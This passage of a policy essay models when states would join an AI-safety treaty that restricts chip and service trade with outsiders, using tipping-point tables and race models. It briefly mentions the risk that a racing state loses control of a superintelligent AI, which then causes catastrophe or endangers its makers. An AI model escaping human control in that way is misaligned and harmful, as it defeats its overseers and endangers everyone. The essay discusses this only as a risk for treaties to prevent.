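In the pollution example, α was 5 and β was 2, so a state gained 3 by free riding. Suppose free riding is more tempting with AI and α is 8, which doubles the gain to 6. The table shows how much better off a state is if it joins than if it stays out, with β at 2 and c at 0 throughout.

| Other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
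| α = 5, b = 3 | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| α = 8, b = 3 | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| α = 5, b = 1 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| α = 8, b = 1 | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | None |
| α = 5, b = 0.5 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | None |

When trade with each partner is worth 3, the greater temptation to stay out raises the tipping point from 2.5 other members to 3. A state is indifferent between joining and staying out if three others have joined, and wants to join only if all four have. When trade is worth 1, the formula gives a tipping point of 5, but there are only four other states. Even if all four have joined, the remaining state is better off by 2 staying out, so the threat of losing trade brings in nobody.

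Domestic chip production can make the threat of a trade cut-off ineffective even if the temptation to free ride is no greater for AI than it was for pollution. If α stays at 5 but a state can make most of the chips it needs, so that b falls to 0.5, the state loses 2 from a complete cut-off and gains 3 from free riding.

Moderate changes can also combine to remove the incentive to join. Suppose α is 8, b is 3, and smugglers restore half of the lost trade, so that c is 1.5. The last outsider then loses 6 from a complete cut-off, exactly what it gains by free riding, so it has no reason to join.

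Benefits that only members receive work in the other direction. Scholefield and colleagues mention a shared international research laboratory as one possibility. With α at 8 and b at 1, a benefit worth 2.5 to each member would cut the net gain from free riding to 3.5 and create a tipping point at 3.75. Greater fear of AI would also help, because a government that fears a catastrophe values its own restraint more.

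The model assumes that a state's gain from free riding stays the same however many others join. This fits AI badly, because a state trying to win an AI race may gain more as its rivals join the treaty and stop competing. Suppose b is 3, and the gain starts at 3 and rises by 3 with each state that joins. The last outsider then loses 12 in trade but gains 15 by staying out, so there is no tipping point.

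### Chip importers

Real states differ in what they buy, what they sell and how much they want to build the most advanced AI. If outsiders retaliate, a state is better off joining when its trade with members exceeds its trade with outsiders by more than its gain from free riding.

Most states import AI chips and have little prospect of leading in AI, so they would give up fairly little by joining many of the proposed treaties. Suppose an importer's AI trade is worth 12 in total: 8 with the United States, 2 with China, and 1 each with a maker of chip equipment and another importer. It gains 1 by free riding if it stays out. If only the equipment maker and the other importer have joined, the importer would keep 2 in trade by joining and lose the 10 with the United States and China. If only the United States has joined, it would keep 8 and lose 4, which leaves it 3 better off than staying out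 and free riding. One member can be enough to make joining worthwhile if it is the importer's main supplier.

That gives the United States much more power over importers than any group of middle powers has, though rich importers can demand something in return for their cooperation. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and used its money, energy and location to win large concessions.

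Importers may also avoid choosing a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses South Korea, Singapore and India to explain how states between the great powers delay, hedge and align selectively. Hedging works best when the United States and China compete for partners. If both belonged to the same treaty, an importer that stayed out would have no other large supplier.

The threat to importers also depends on technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that the great powers' leverage will depend partly on whether American-controlled chips remain scarce and on how far widely available models lag behind the best ones. An importer that can run a good free model on plentiful chips is close to the table's b = 0.5 row.

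### Suppliers of chips and equipment

A few middle powers control steps in chipmaking that other countries cannot quickly copy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, fast memory, wafers and other materials that the American technology industry needs. None of them leads in AI models, so if a treaty restricted their exports, they would mainly lose sales.

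The supplier states' largest customers could probably bring them into the treaty. These states also depend on one another and on the United States. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Taiwan's leading chip factories need foreign equipment, software, materials and buyers. A supplier would have little trade left outside the treaty if its main customers and sources of technology had all joined.

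The suppliers would find it harder to put pressure on a superpower, because they would be cutting off some of their best customers and the effect might not last. According to the proposal for a middle-powers agreement, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies, but superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years.

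Brookings advises against using these supplies as a threat at all, because this would invite a confrontation with Washington. Forethought suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States instead, since the United States needs their help to beat China. A supplier that got a good deal would have more to lose by joining a coalition against both superpowers.

### The two leading AI powers

Denying chips to China would put little new pressure on it to join a treaty, because the United States and its allies already withhold their best chips. They could offer to restore sales if China joined, but Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips they can already get.

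Outsiders could hurt the United States by refusing to buy its AI services or by withholding equipment and memory. But what the other does about AI probably matters more to each power than trade does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that slows down to make its AI safer becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. Members also have more reason to carry out a threat to withhold chips, since slowing an outsider down improves their relative position.

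*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, though a state that pauses can still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control and causes a catastrophe for both.

The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's formulas give these results:

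| Harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

In the middle range, the two states already face a coordination game without any trade restriction. If they are less certain that superintelligence is achievable, the limits of that range fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so less fear of catastrophe is enough for a pause.

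The model has no trade penalty, but subtracting a loss from the payoff of a state that races would add one. Suppose there is little uncertainty and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If one state pauses, the other prefers to pause even without a penalty. If one state races, the other will pause only if the penalty for racing is worth nearly a fifth of a safe win. A government that valued a safe win at ten years of national output would have to face a loss of nearly two years' output. A restriction that cost it a tenth of its output every year would take almost two decades to add up to that loss.

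*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also models agreements between two blocs. It treats an agreement as more stable when a bloc gains less of an advantage in the race by breaking it first. Monitoring chips can reduce that advantage directly, whereas a trade penalty leaves it intact and adds an economic cost to breaking the agreement.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models sanctions and rewards in an AI race, and cites Barrett's 2016 article on treaties as coordination games. But no published model appears to combine an AI race with a treaty that many states can join and that restricts trade with non-parties.

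### Could middle powers tip a superpower?

Under the plan for the middle-powers agreement, the coalition would grow until one superpower joins to isolate its rival, and the rival would then join too. The tipping model supports part of this, but the coalition has to become very large before a superpower would lose more by staying out than by joining.

Suppose a superpower's AI trade is worth 12, of which 11 is with middle powers and 1 is with the other superpower. If middle powers accounting for 4 of this trade have joined the treaty, the superpower would save 4 by joining but lose 8 to retaliation by the states still outside. It would stay out even if it gained nothing from developing AI. If every middle power has joined, the superpower would save 11 by joining and lose 1, so it would join if developing AI was worth less than 10 to it.

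A coalition that had only just reached its 20 per cent starting threshold would probably be far from the tipping point, but it could still recruit smaller states that trade heavily with its members.

Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that the first superpower would be much harder to bring in than the second, because it would have to stop while its rival was still racing. Once it had stopped, its rival might want to stop even without a trade penalty. A coalition could reduce this problem by letting a superpower sign with obligations that begin only once its rival has signed too.

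### Picking off members one by one

A commenter on the middle-powers proposal objected that the United States could press each member separately and make it attractive to leave early. According to Brookings, Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security relationships. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots and industry, would be exposed to such pressure because it plans to use about 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips.

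American officials have shown little sympathy for independent groups of middle powers. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that on 14 July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said these countries had no coherent basis for alignment. According to The Strategist's *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it*, Colby also called access to the American defence industry "a privilege, not a right". The draft letter about Pax Silica warned its recipients against joining "duplicative initiatives", without naming China. Brookings thinks this wording is broad enough to cover groups unrelated to China.

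In the five-state model, the United States might need to get only one member to leave. Suppose the United States is the only outsider, b is 3 and α is 5. Each of the four members is 3 better off staying than leaving, so a threat or bribe worth more than 3 is enough to make one of them leave. Each of the remaining three would then gain 3 by leaving, without further pressure.

One of the proposal's designers agreed that this was a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 would hold the remaining three members together if they expected one another to impose it. But like the exit terms in MIRI's draft, such penalties might deter states from joining, and a collapsing coalition might not impose them.

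The designer put more weight on conviction, since leaders who believed that an American victory in the race would at best end their own state's independence would be hard to bribe. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the same researchers, argues that a middle power allied with the winner would have no protection if that superpower later violated its sovereignty. Governments that already rely on the United States for their defence may worry less about that danger than about losing American protection immediately.

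### A prize worth any loss of trade

Another objection is that trade penalties will not stop a superpower that expects a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every rival. The commenter thought American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic costs if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away. In the model, the gain from free-riding would then be so large that no value of trade creates a tipping point.

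The designer agreed that this was reasonable, and said it was why the proposal goes beyond trade. The agreement would recognise a right to use force in self-defence against the most dangerous AI research. The designer also thought that economic penalties could slow a superpower's programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. But that would be a different use of trade restrictions, since their purpose would be to gain time rather than to make membership worthwhile.

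Nobody knows whether an AI lead would bring a decisive advantage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leading country's advantage can only grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how a country could turn an AI lead into a decisive advantage. If the loser of a race would keep much of its wealth and security, national leaders have less reason to sacrifice trade to win. But leaders who believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage could ignore a trade threat even if that belief is false.

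The belief may also give them a reason to stop, because an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would endanger its makers too if they lost control of it. MIRI's *The Coalition* makes a related argument by comparing an AI agreement with the alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Rivals can make great sacrifices to cooperate when they share a serious enough threat. If both superpowers came to see AI as such a threat, trade restrictions would be needed mainly for third countries.

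### How quickly each threat works

The loss from a restriction changes over time, because a ban on services takes effect at once and a ban on chips only gradually. The figures below are invented, for a state that gains 3 from free-riding. The state gradually replaces foreign services with open models, runs short of modern chips, and eventually makes its own chips.

| Time since the ban | Loss from services | Loss from chips | Total loss per partner | Tipping point |
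|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

Chip denial is a weak threat against a government that thinks it is about to win the AI race. A patient government would weigh all these losses before deciding whether to join, but one that expected the race to end within two years would count only the losses from those years, when the ban does much less damage.

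A government can cut off AI services quickly, as happened in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it shut the models down for everyone on 12 June.

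The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was a dispute with a company, so it is weak evidence of how a foreign government would respond. But it shows that suppliers can restore services within days of a deal, which makes access a useful reward for joining. A treaty would also need to define outsiders in a way that companies could check, such as by where a business is based, or its members might lose access too.

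Chips also affect how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers in which the penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome in the model. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In Gan's illustrative example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Monitoring good enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

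If the trailing country had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Denying chips to an outsider could therefore give members more time to respond, even if it never joined.

However, advance warning also helps non-parties prepare for the restrictions. The Montreal Protocol's parties announced their export ban years before it began, which gave states time to ratify. A similar delay in an AI treaty would also give states time to buy chips, and Brookings already recommends that middle powers build strategic stocks. Members could limit sales to undecided states as soon as the treaty opened for signature, but those states would then lose trade before they had a fair chance to join.
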